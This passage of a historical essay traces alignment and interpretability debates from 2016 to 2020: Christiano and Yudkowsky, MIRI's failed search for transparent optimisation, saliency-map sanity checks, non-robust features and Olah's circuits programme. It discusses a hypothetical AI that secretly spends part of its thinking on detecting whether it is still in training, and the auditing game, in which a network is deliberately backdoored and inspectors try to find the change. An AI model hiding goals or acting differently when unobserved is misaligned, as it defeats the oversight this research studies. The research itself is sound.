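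Christiano replied that under his plan a network only had to avoid failures from which people could never recover, not match their intentions exactly. It could avoid them by leaving a wide margin around anything that looked catastrophic. He also predicted that adversarial training would probably make a network resist small changes to photographs, if the network was large enough and had enough data.

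So far, Yudkowsky's expectation about squiggles has held up better than many people hoped. Five years later, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that even the most advanced systems, including some with superhuman ability in a narrow field, were vulnerable to adversarial attack. Greater capability had not solved the problem by itself. This does not settle whether Christiano's more modest target is achievable, because most such attacks cause mistakes rather than malign failures.

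*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* came closer to testing the idea of a wide margin. The researchers trained a classifier to reject passages of fiction in which somebody gets hurt, and built a tool to help people find passages it wrongly accepted. They found they could set the classifier to be very conservative. But an injury in a story is much easier to recognise than an attempt to mislead an overseer, so the experiment had little to do with X-and-only-X.

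Yudkowsky's other objection was about checking a system's reasoning one step at a time. He argued that if people could inspect each step for properties that add up to an intelligent and aligned system, they would already know how to build such a system directly. This claim seems too strong, because people can often check things they could not have produced, as when a mathematician follows a proof she would never have found.

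But people can check a proof because every step is on the page. Yudkowsky argued that much of human intelligence is not in words. A person who could reason aloud about Go but learned nothing from playing it would not have general intelligence, and no one can check the step "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go" by reading a transcript. If he was right, inspectors would have to understand the intuition itself, which in a neural network means understanding the weights and activations.

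In the same discussion, a commenter asked Christiano about a system that spends 99% of its thinking on helpful work and the other 1%, well hidden, on working out whether it is still in training. Christiano accepted that interpretability would fail if the tools could not detect that 1%. The tools would have to give people a very good chance of noticing whenever a system was thinking something catastrophically dangerous. That was far beyond what researchers could do in 2018, though it required less than a complete understanding of the network.

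### MIRI looks for a transparent alternative

*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) announced that MIRI was starting to explore new research directions. In November 2018, Soares (2018) explained MIRI's reasons in an update he wrote with other MIRI staff. He expected that even after major progress on making existing systems robust, an AGI that worked on similar principles would remain "too opaque to align in practice".

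He argued for this by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread human genes, but it produced people who want other things and who use birth control. He thought people might similarly reach AGI through huge amounts of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, and find that the system's goals were very different from the ones it was trained for.

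Christiano had answered a similar argument in the discussion of Yudkowsky's challenge. He wrote that no one was trying to prevent this outcome during evolution, whereas people training an AI would test it in situations where the intended goal and the likely alternatives conflict, and would try to find out what it was thinking. They could also use an overseer nearly as smart as the system. The comparison with evolution therefore shows that the problem exists, but is weaker evidence of how hard it is to solve.

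MIRI responded by looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed to be transparent from the start. Soares wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent but much easier to align. MIRI was also trying to find components of thinking that people could understand as thinking, without returning to the older kind of AI in which programmers write the rules by hand. Its researchers were building software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language suited to reasoning mathematically about programs.

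MIRI's optimisation method would have had to be transparent and also produce things that people could read. Gradient descent is easy to understand, but people can't read the network it produces.

One commenter on the update doubted that any method could do this, because a program that recognises cats is bound to be complicated, whatever its design. Even if a designer tried to build it from reusable pieces, each about the size of a human thought, the commenter expected the result would probably still be incomprehensible. Muehlhauser had raised the same doubt in 2013 about Bayesian networks with 100,000 nodes. MIRI published nothing that would let outsiders judge whether it had an answer.

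MIRI had decided to keep most new results private unless there was a particular reason to release them. Soares worried that a better theory of optimisation might help others build more powerful AI, and said that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to consider that risk in advance. He acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to get useful criticism, attract researchers and raise money. The policy also meant that almost nobody outside MIRI could examine the main alternative to inspecting neural networks.

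### Would a transparent design have to compete?

Christiano had already raised a practical objection to this kind of work. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that MIRI's theoretical research could solve the central problems, rather than postpone them, mainly if people planned to avoid large-scale machine learning altogether. He called avoiding it "a very serious handicap". He did not think it was obvious whether beating Google to AGI without large-scale machine learning was more promising than proving P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in mathematics.

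Yudkowsky could hardly dismiss the objection, because he had used it himself. He would take Christiano's scheme seriously only if, among other conditions, it slowed a system down by a factor closer to 20 than to a million, since no project would be far enough ahead of its rivals to absorb a larger slowdown. Christiano was stricter, and thought that a scheme with even a tenfold slowdown was almost totally doomed. Yet Soares wrote that MIRI's methods would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon, and that MIRI was not trying to match modern machine learning in efficiency, speed of development or ease of use.

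One possible reply is that building an aligned AGI might not require giving up neural networks completely. A commenter on the exchange reported that Soares expected any aligned AGI to combine ordinary machine learning for narrow tasks with components of a different kind. Another is that early versions of a method are often inefficient, and MIRI wanted its new foundations to be broadly useful in time.

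Soares's main reply was that MIRI was not trying to build a competing product. He described its aim as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 but a student today can learn to reason about correctly. The ideas that came out of this work might help whoever builds AGI. He compared one possible outcome to interval arithmetic, the calculation with ranges used in the verification example above. It doesn't make computers faster, but people use it when they need to know how large an error could be.

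This answers the objection to the research, but not the objection to relying on a transparent design to make the world safer. Interval arithmetic is useful because it works on the computers people already have. A transparent AI much weaker than its opaque rivals would help only if the project building it had a very long lead, or if governments prevented everyone else from building the opaque kind. Soares noted that if deep learning was already close to AGI, most of the benefit of MIRI's research would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. In that case the new theory would have to make neural networks easier to understand or to train safely, and MIRI would again face the problem it had hoped to avoid.

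### How the programme ended

MIRI added eight research staff in the two years to the end of 2019. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) recalled that MIRI had reported "steady progress" in December 2019. A year after that report, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described less concrete progress than expected and announced that MIRI was scaling the work back and looking for approaches with better odds. In a passage quoted in *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the new directions had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep making them their main focus.

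The decision applied only to the directions begun in 2017, and MIRI went on publishing some of its other theoretical work. The decision did not make MIRI more hopeful about neural networks. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

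The failure is some evidence that a transparent replacement for gradient descent is hard to find, since a group that badly wanted one had searched for more than three years. It is only weak evidence that none exists, because this was one small organisation's attempt, and Christiano's warning against claiming that a problem cannot be solved applies to MIRI's approach as much as to his own. Most of the work stayed private, so outsiders could not tell whether the researchers had found a method that was transparent but too weak, one that was powerful but no easier to read, or no workable method at all. The competition objection was therefore never really tested. In practice, anyone who hoped to align AI in the near future now had to work with neural networks, whether or not the networks could be read.

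## 2016 to 2019: explanations that misled, and features people do not see

In these years, most people who wanted to explain a neural network's output used saliency maps, a simpler tool than feature visualization. A saliency map shows which pixels most affect the output. If a network classifies a photograph as a junco, a small bird, the map might be bright on the bird and dark on the branch, and viewers will probably conclude that the network relied on the bird. Between 2017 and 2019, several experiments showed that this conclusion can be badly wrong.

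### From gradients to pictures

Let $S(x)$ be the score that the network gives "junco" for photograph $x$. As in feature visualization, back-propagation supplies the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel gets brighter. A saliency map simply displays the size of that rate at each pixel $i$:

$$E(x)_i=\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013).

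A gradient describes only very small changes, which can hide something important. Suppose the score equals some quantity $x$ up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything larger. At $x=3$ the gradient is 0, so the map is dark, although the score would collapse if $x$ fell to 0. One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a blank input $\bar x$ to the real one and multiplies by the distance:

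$$(x-\bar x)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the result is $3\times\tfrac13=1$, the whole score. Another variant, guided back-propagation, discards negative values as it works back through the network. By 2018 there were many such methods, and researchers had often judged them by how good their pictures looked.

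### Maps that barely depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried a test that doesn't depend on how the maps look to people. They computed maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, and computed the maps again. In their largest experiment, they did this to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the pixels until nothing the network had learned was left.

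Maps of the plain gradient changed substantially, as they should. Maps from guided back-propagation did not change, however much of the network the researchers had randomized. With integrated gradients, the outline of a junco was still visible after several stages of randomization. Somebody who looked only at the outline would have missed that the signed correlation between the old and new values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

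In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorising the examples, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided back-propagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for the network's answer. They gave the example of CT scans, where an explanation that stays the same after the diagnoses are assigned at random cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

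If a map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, it cannot reveal a fault that training introduced. It can still look convincing because it depends on the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. People expect a good classifier to use the bird in a photograph, so they accept an outline of the bird as confirmation.

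This happens partly because some methods multiply the gradient by the picture, so the picture remains visible even if the gradient is random. The structure of convolutional networks also contributes. In a network with one convolutional layer of 3 × 3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. Across a patch of clear sky the same units are active, so the gradient is constant. At the edge of a wing different units are active, so the gradient changes, even if the filter is random. If Pomerleau had relied on such a map, the edge of the road would probably have stood out whether or not the network used it to steer.

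Passing the test proves little, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass. Failing it may also be weaker evidence against a method than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. Its experiments put two objects in each picture, such as a shape and a digit, and trained networks to name just one of them. Guided back-propagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The method can therefore depend on what a network has learned, at least when the picture contains competing objects. But the researchers knew beforehand which object mattered. For most real networks, people want a map because nobody knows what the correct one would look like, so they cannot check it this way.

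### How little it takes to change an explanation

Plain gradients pass the randomisation tests, but they have another weakness. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for tiny changes to a photograph that would alter the explanation and leave the classification alone. If $I(x)$ is the saliency map and $D$ measures how different two maps are, the search is for the change $\delta$ that solves

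$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with every } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ and the same predicted label.}$$

They used 512 ImageNet photographs that their network classified correctly, and changed each brightness value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. In one photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the bright part of the map from the truck to a cloud above it. The network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

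Random changes of the same size also altered the maps. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This figure overstates the maps' instability, because the random changes mostly moved importance to nearby pixels and left the overall shape of the map intact. Moving importance to a different part of the image required changes found by deliberate search.

Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked a different kind of explanation, which picks out the training examples that most influenced a decision. For one photograph of a sunflower, the method picked out other sunflowers and yellow petals. After an imperceptible change to the photograph, it picked out pink and red roses, even though the network still classified the photograph as a sunflower, with higher confidence than before.

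They traced the problem to the number of pixels. In a simple model that applies a curved function to a weighted sum of the inputs, the relative change in the map is proportional to $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight on input $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change to that input. If an attacker shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, this sum equals $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. With $d$ weights of equal size whose squares add up to 1, the sum is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For a colour photograph with 150,000 numbers, $\sqrt d$ is about 387, so many invisible changes to the photograph add up to a large change in the map.

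Ghorbani and colleagues said that the maps were not wrong. Each map correctly described how sensitive the network was at that exact input, and that sensitivity really did change over a tiny distance. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it won't help a doctor who is deciding where to take a biopsy and gets different answers from two scans that look identical. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) also cites research on altering models so that their explanations mislead.

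### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Small changes that add up also explain how a network can classify a slightly altered photograph of something else as an ostrich. Such images are called adversarial examples, and many researchers regarded the errors they cause as defects that better networks would not have. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the network is often responding to something real that people cannot see.

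They used "feature" for any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, whether or not a network represents it. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst small change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

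A useful feature that fails the second condition is "non-robust". In an invented example, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Pictures of cats contain a faint pattern that moves each number up or down by 0.01, and pictures of dogs contain the opposite pattern. The numbers also vary independently by about 0.2 for other reasons, so nobody could see the pattern. But a program that adds the numbers that the cat pattern raises and subtracts those it lowers gets a signal of about 31 against noise of about 11, and is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker can reverse the answer by moving every number by 0.02 against the pattern, a change that is also too small to see.

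Ilyas and colleagues built two kinds of dataset to find out whether real photographs contain such features. They mainly used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, also made up of 3,072 numbers each, sorted into ten classes.

The first kind was meant to contain only robust features. They began with a network that had learned to resist small changes through adversarial training. For each training picture, say of a frog, they adjusted a randomly chosen picture until it produced nearly the same activations as the frog in the network's last layer before the output. They labelled the result "frog". Features that the robust network used should now match the label, and any others should be unrelated to it because the starting picture was random. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of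 the robust one.

| How the network was trained | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Under attacks of size 0.25 | Under attacks of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training on the "robust" dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training on the control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly, changes each number by only about two of the 256 brightness levels. The third network was trained without any attacks, yet it resisted many of them, so the data must be part of the reason ordinary networks are vulnerable.

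In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training picture and made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network assigned the picture to that class. They then used that class as the picture's label. In one version, they always chose the next class in the list, so all the birds were labelled "cat". To a person, the dataset looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on it and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

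The new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned from the visible features, it would have called the test birds cats, but it gave these shifted answers only 16.2% of the time. So it had learned mostly from the invisible changes, even though the visible features matched the training labels perfectly. In another version, which chose the new labels at random, accuracy was 63.3%. On a set of ImageNet photographs in nine groups, accuracy was higher, at 64.4% with shifted labels and 87.9% with random ones, but these figures are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the 203 underlying categories.

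Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks use predictive patterns people cannot see, because ordinary training rewards only accuracy. A tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. They argued that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as the network depends on patterns people cannot see. They extended the argument to feature visualization because the constraints that make its pictures recognisable may also hide patterns the network uses.

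### The discussion in Distill

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, in a discussion organised by Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments and that no attempt failed. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, two of those who repeated the mislabelling experiment, had been sceptical at first.

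Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the effect depends on how the adversarial examples are made. He searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These changes fooled their target 99.3% of the time and a freshly trained network 1.7% of the time. Changes made by the standard method fooled a freshly trained network 82.5% of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with his changes, the resulting network got 2.8% of real pictures right and gave the shifted answer for 70.8%. It had learned the visible features and nothing useful from the invisible changes.

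He also invented a task with no non-robust features, in which a network had to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones. A simple rule can do this perfectly even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. But when he mislabelled a tenth of the pictures and trained a network until it had memorised them, a change of 0.01 could reverse almost any answer.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that some adversarial examples are bugs, and that they had never meant to deny it. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful but invisible patterns would remain. This claim is weaker than the original paper's title suggests, and much easier to defend. It also fits the fact that the same adversarial example often fools several networks. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that programs different people wrote in a hurry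 would be unlikely to share the same bug.

Goh worried that the adversarial changes might also introduce traces of the visible features. He found that these contributed slightly to the results when the new labels were random, but he found no evidence of this when each class was given the next class's label. Ilyas and colleagues had designed that version partly to rule out this possibility. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues suggested a possible reason. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse in a field as a frog. A second network trained on that mistake will learn the same association, which is often correct.

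### Alien concepts or unfamiliar statistics?

Sceptics worried that a capable network might use concepts that humans lack, presumably ones that people could not grasp even with a full description. Nothing in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments required such a concept, although their results are sometimes taken as evidence for this worry. The faint cat pattern in the invented example is invisible, but anyone can understand the rule once it is written down, and can check it with a calculator. The link between green and frogs is even more ordinary.

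However, nobody listed the invisible features that a deep network was using. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, could show candidates only for linear models, where a feature is a weighted sum of pixels. He also noted that under the paper's definition a "non-robust" feature could be an ordinary visible one with some useless, fragile noise mixed in. The reply conceded this about the definition but argued that a network trained on such mixtures would have failed the mislabelling test. Four years later, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) still questioned whether these features are really useful. Unfamiliar statistics seem the more likely explanation for image classifiers, but the experiments can't rule out something stranger, and they provide very little evidence about what a network that makes plans would represent.

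Even the modest interpretation suggests that an inspector who works by looking at pictures will miss some of what a network relies on, because it will show up only in measurements. It also weakens the hope that networks will come to use human concepts because those are the best ones for the task.

Adversarial training offers some reassurance because it pushes a network towards features that people recognise. Ilyas and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gradients of such networks looked more meaningful to people. But the training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about four and a half percentage points, and it discourages only patterns that a particular kind of small change can destroy. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued in their comment that researchers should think about robustness much more broadly, and Ilyas and colleagues agreed in their reply.

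### Lipton on what "interpretability" means

Some of the trouble with saliency maps comes from the vagueness of their goal, interpretability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the reasons people gave for wanting interpretability were "diverse and occasionally discordant". He thought people demand interpretability when a model's formal objective differs from what its users want. For example, a bank can train a model to predict defaults, but fairness is much harder to score, so people ask to see the model's reasoning.

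*On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) summarises his main distinction, between transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works, and it can apply to the model as a whole ("simulatability") or to each input, parameter and calculation ("decomposability"). Post-hoc explanation concerns what else people can learn from the model, whether or not they understand how it works. A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation. It leaves the network as opaque as before, so it needs a separate check like Adebayo and colleagues' test.

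Lipton also questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He had a point, since a linear model over 960 pixels is hardly easier to read than a decision tree over them. So MIRI's preference for readable designs combined two requirements, that the parts be few and that people recognise them.

Lipton arguably makes interpretability depend too much on what people want. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) places him among those who treat it as a practical construction for human purposes rather than a way to learn about an independent reality. For alignment, that view can't be complete. People's purposes determine which question they ask about a network, but whether ALVINN steered by the grass did not depend on anyone's purposes, and an explanation that left out the grass would have been false even if people found it satisfying.

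### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people should use inherently interpretable models when the stakes are high, rather than try to explain opaque ones after the fact. She warned that explanations of black boxes were likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm, and described cases in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where an interpretable model might replace an opaque one.

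The saliency experiments support her first point. A hospital that trusted maps from guided back-propagation might have been better off with no explanation, because it would have known that it lacked one. Her advice is also persuasive where a decision depends on a few meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and previous convictions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had given the same advice about mortgages.

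One reply is that her objection applies to explanations nobody has checked, and that people can check them. Adebayo and colleagues' tests exposed some bad methods quickly and with little effort. Carter and colleagues checked what their activation atlas suggested by pasting a baseball into an image. Models designed to be readable need checking too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch, but still uses Adebayo and colleagues' test to check whether the regions the classifier highlights depend on its weights.

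Limiting a model to features people recognise may also make it less accurate, because Ilyas and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary image classifier gets some of its accuracy from features people can't see. Losing a few percentage points may be acceptable in a courtroom. But in 2019 nobody had a readable design for a general AI, even a less accurate one, and MIRI was still looking for one.

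## 2019 and early 2020: Olah's case that networks can be read, and the objections

Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's Clarity team, which worked on interpretability, had spent years studying the insides of image networks, but by late 2019 almost nothing in writing explained why he thought this would make advanced AI safer. That November Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher writing as evhub (2019), set out Olah's reasons in a post called *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah replied that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". Olah credited many of the ideas to a community around the journal Distill, not all of whose members agreed with him about safety.

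According to Hubinger, one of the biggest differences between Olah and others in AI safety was his belief that very strong interpretability was possible at all.

### A network as a very long program

A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions for a machine. Olah imagined reversing this process for a neural network, turning its weights into code that people can understand. The code might be tens of millions of lines long, like the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. But he thought people could produce it with enough effort, even if they had to inspect every neuron.

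His team had already found a pattern that gives an idea of what one line might look like. Many image networks have separate detectors for dogs facing left and dogs facing right, and then combine the two:

$$\text{dog}=\max(\text{dog facing left},\ \text{dog facing right})$$

Researchers use "circuit" to mean a group of connected units that carries out an identifiable computation like this. A real network only approximates the formula, using weighted sums and thresholds. But unlike a saliency map, the formula is a claim about how the network works, and people can check it against the weights.

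In the comments on Hubinger's post, Wei Dai asked what it meant for the code to be "faithful" to the network. He did not see how the code could give identical outputs, since a network calculates with continuous quantities and code like the Linux kernel is discrete. He was also unsure how the approach could work if the code only had to capture the important elements. Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team, answered that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because computers round numbers as they calculate and exact agreement is nearly impossible. His working definition was that people could replace the original network with the interpretable one without affecting its final accuracy. They could round the weights and delete any that did not affect accuracy, but he was not interested in approximations of the original. He also thought people can understand numerical algorithms as well as discrete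 ones.

This definition is easy to test, but it is too weak for ruling out a hidden goal. Accuracy is an average, so two networks that are each right 90% of the time could disagree on as many as 20% of pictures. The permission to delete weights is more worrying. If some weights matter only on one input in a billion, deleting them would almost certainly not change the accuracy on a test set of 50,000 pictures. The readable version would then be missing the behaviour that inspectors most needed to find. If $f$ is the original network and $g$ the readable one, a safety guarantee needs something closer to

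$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every input } x,$$

and nobody can establish that by running the two side by side on a sample.

Dai suggested trying the idea on a toy network of about 100 neurons. Goh replied that the team was already working through "a fairly sophisticated vision model" and making progress.

A faithful translation might also be unreadable. Dai guessed that a human-level AI trained purely for capability and then turned into code would have so many modules and interactions that no team could understand it. Ben Pace, who helped to run the forum, called the Linux comparison "breathtakingly ambitious and incredibly useful", but pointed out that it is usually very hard to secure a codebase that wasn't designed with security in mind. The Linux kernel illustrates his point, since anyone can read its code and programmers still find security holes in it.

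### The predicted curve

Hubinger described a curve that Olah used to show how interpretability might change as models get stronger. The simplest models are clear. A linear regression, for example, is a weighted sum whose weights people can read directly. Somewhat stronger models are confusing, Olah theorized, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. A small network might be able to represent "brown and furry" but not "dog". Stronger models can represent the real concept, so they become clearer again. Olah expected this improvement to continue until around human level. Beyond that, he thought models would use concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien to people.

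If the curve is right, interpretability should be useful up to and including AGI, though perhaps not far past it. Hubinger suspected the final decline only reflected the limits of human inspectors. He thought an amplified overseer, a person working with AI assistants as Christiano had proposed, might keep up with stronger models.

Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is easier to interpret than AlexNet. This is weak support for a curve that changes direction twice. Two networks can show a rise, but not the peak at human level or the decline after it, and neither network was anywhere near human level in general. They also differ in design, and GoogLeNet has far fewer weights than AlexNet, so the comparison is little help in predicting what happens as networks get larger. Olah and his colleagues had already noted that GoogLeNet's neurons seemed unusually meaningful,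 for reasons they did not know. Bau and colleagues' ranking of networks fits the predicted rise, but they also found that batch normalisation made a network slightly more accurate and much less interpretable, so interpretability evidently depends on more than a network's strength.

Daniel Filan, a doctoral student working on transparency, made a more fundamental criticism when he reviewed Hubinger's post about a year later. He was sympathetic to the post and had nominated it for a review of the best writing of 2019, but he thought that stronger classifiers only appear to use concepts close to human ones. He argued that it is hard to reason confidently about a network's concept until somebody can explain how the network constructs it. He pointed out that an unconstrained search for images that activate a neuron produces bizarre pictures, which suggests that people do not really understand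 what the neuron represents.

Filan also argued that a network's concepts might be easy to understand but very hard to find, a distinction the curve does not make. People easily understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. This seems right, and it means that even if the whole curve were correct, it would not show that anyone could read a human-level network.

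One commenter asked Olah where he would put AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself go and became stronger than any human player. Olah said he could only speculate without examining it. He assumed it had abstractions that human players lack, but said that even ordinary image networks have abstractions people lack until they have studied the networks for a long time. Studying them had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped people could understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort. On the downward slope, as he pictured it, concepts would be extremely useful to anyone who mastered them but would take more and more work to master.

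On this reading, "alien" concepts may still be comprehensible, and the slope shows that understanding them takes increasing effort. This reading also makes the horizontal axis harder to interpret, because a program can be far beyond human level at go and have no other abilities, so there may be a different curve for every task. Rohin Shah noted that AI systems tend to become superhuman sooner in subjects that do not come naturally to people, such as DNA or protein folding. If so, inspectors may have to deal with alien concepts in some fields well before anyone builds a general AI.

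### Shah's forecast

Rohin Shah had made a similar prediction. In August 2019 he told the research project AI Impacts that AI systems would probably become easier to interpret as they came to use the features that people use. He thought they would eventually find better concepts that people do not share, but he expected systems ten times more intelligent than people to rely mostly on concepts that people can understand. He later wrote in his newsletter that this was very similar to Olah's picture, which he had not known about at the time.

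He reasoned that a network trained on a narrow task can get by with features that work only on that task. He mentioned a neuron that apparently detected "lemon tennis balls". A system that must handle many kinds of tasks needs features that are useful nearly everywhere, such as objects, three-dimensional space, causes and agents. He thought deception was probably another. An inspector might then find a neuron that activates when one person in a conversation is trying to deceive the other.

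This may answer Ilyas and colleagues' results, because patterns that people cannot see may be useful for sorting small photographs into ten classes and nearly useless for anything else. But Shah said that his view was mostly raw intuition, and that "10X as intelligent as humans" was a terrible way to make it precise. Nobody can measure intelligence on such a scale, so the forecast is difficult to check. His agreement with Olah is also weaker evidence than it might be, because Shah knew Olah's earlier research and used it to explain his view.

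For systems more than ten times smarter than people, Shah proposed handing the problem to the systems at the tenfold level. This has the same weakness as relying on an amplified overseer. If the inspecting systems are not trustworthy, people could put very little trust in their reports on the next generation, so people would have to get the earlier inspections right.

### Would success with images carry over?

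Pace wrote that Olah seemed optimistic because he had made steady progress and saw no reason in principle why it would stop. Olah thought this was fair. He said the classic reply was that his approach wouldn't work on models with some particular property. Common examples were lacking visual features, carrying memory from one step to the next, being trained by reinforcement learning, planning, being very large and using language. He considered this a reasonable concern, more so for some of these properties than others, and accepted that his line of work might stop making progress.

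Olah replied that in 2013 nobody expected this much progress on understanding vision models, and many people thought that really understanding them was impossible. He suggested that critics who respond to each success by naming a harder kind of model may be raising their standard each time it is met. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, similarly recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom held that networks were inscrutable "black boxes". He credits Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to open them, but admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his view.

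The history is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that language models or planners are unreadable, but a weaker reason to expect success in reading them, because the progress on vision depended on being able to draw what a neuron detects. People who worried about a superintelligence had always cared about planning, and researchers studied image classifiers because those were what they could study at the time, so Olah's critics were not necessarily changing their standard.

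Filan thought that at least one of these differences might help inspectors, because he considered planning much more likely than image recognition to involve crisp algorithms that people can write down as mathematics. A search through possible moves has a simple structure, whereas nobody has a short definition of what a dog looks like. Even if he is right about planning in general, a trained network may not plan in the tidy way a textbook describes.

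Pace compared Olah's experience with that of Jessica Taylor, who had made little progress on the problems in MIRI's second agenda. The two experiences conflict less than they seem to, since Taylor was looking for theorems and Olah was examining trained networks. Olah did not succeed quickly either. He spent about three years on false starts, such as visualising very small networks, and after DeepDream he spent about two more years working out how to use it as a scientific tool. He said he was probably motivated more by the beauty of what he found than by optimism.

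### What the tools would be for

Olah's main hope was that interpretability would let developers use every available tool to check what a system had learned before they released it. If it had learned something dangerous, they could discard it and train another. He also hoped they would audit continuously as systems became more capable, rather than wait until the last moment.

The activation atlas had already exposed some faults, but finding them depended on an auditor noticing a detail such as a baseball in one part of the map. Olah's team wanted methods that did not require the auditor to "get lucky". They measured progress with what they called the auditing game. One researcher secretly modifies a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the modified network and must use interpretability tools to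 work out exactly what changed, without looking at any pictures that the network gets wrong.

Saliency maps were hard to judge because nobody knows the correct explanation for most networks. The game solves this problem because the person who changed the network knows the explanation. A lucky guess is also unlikely, since 1,000 categories give 499,500 pairs of objects that might trigger a fault of this kind, even before counting the possible wrong answers.

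Success at the game would still be limited evidence that inspection would work on a dangerous system. The auditor knows there is a fault, whereas someone inspecting a real system doesn't know whether there is one and has to decide when to stop looking. A person chose the fault, so it is probably something a person can describe. The altered network also does nothing to hide it. Hubinger's post gave no results from the game, and Filan asked in a review how well the auditors had done. Others later published results from similar games.

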